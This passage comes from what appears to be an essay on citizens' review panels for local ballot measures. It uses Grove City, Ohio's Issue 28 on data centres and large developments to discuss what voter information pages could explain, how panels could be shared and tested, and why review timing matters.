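For Issue 28 in Grove City, Ohio, the page could have included an explanation that a yes vote would require a further public vote on each large data centre, rather than ban them. It could also have noted that the rule covers any development over 50 acres, which might include a housing estate or a factory. A voter who had seen only leaflets about data centres could easily have missed both facts.

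A separate panel for every small town would be expensive. Towns in the same state could share one that looked at electricity prices, water use and tax income, and then hold a single day of local hearings. Researchers could check whether the page worked by showing it to a random half of a sample of voters before the county posted it, then testing both halves on the facts and on each side's arguments.

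A review held after a measure has qualified for the ballot can't change the measure's text. If the Grove City panel had thought 100 megawatts was a more sensible limit than 20, it could only have told voters so. A panel that met before campaigners collected signatures could have suggested the higher figure while they could still change the measure.
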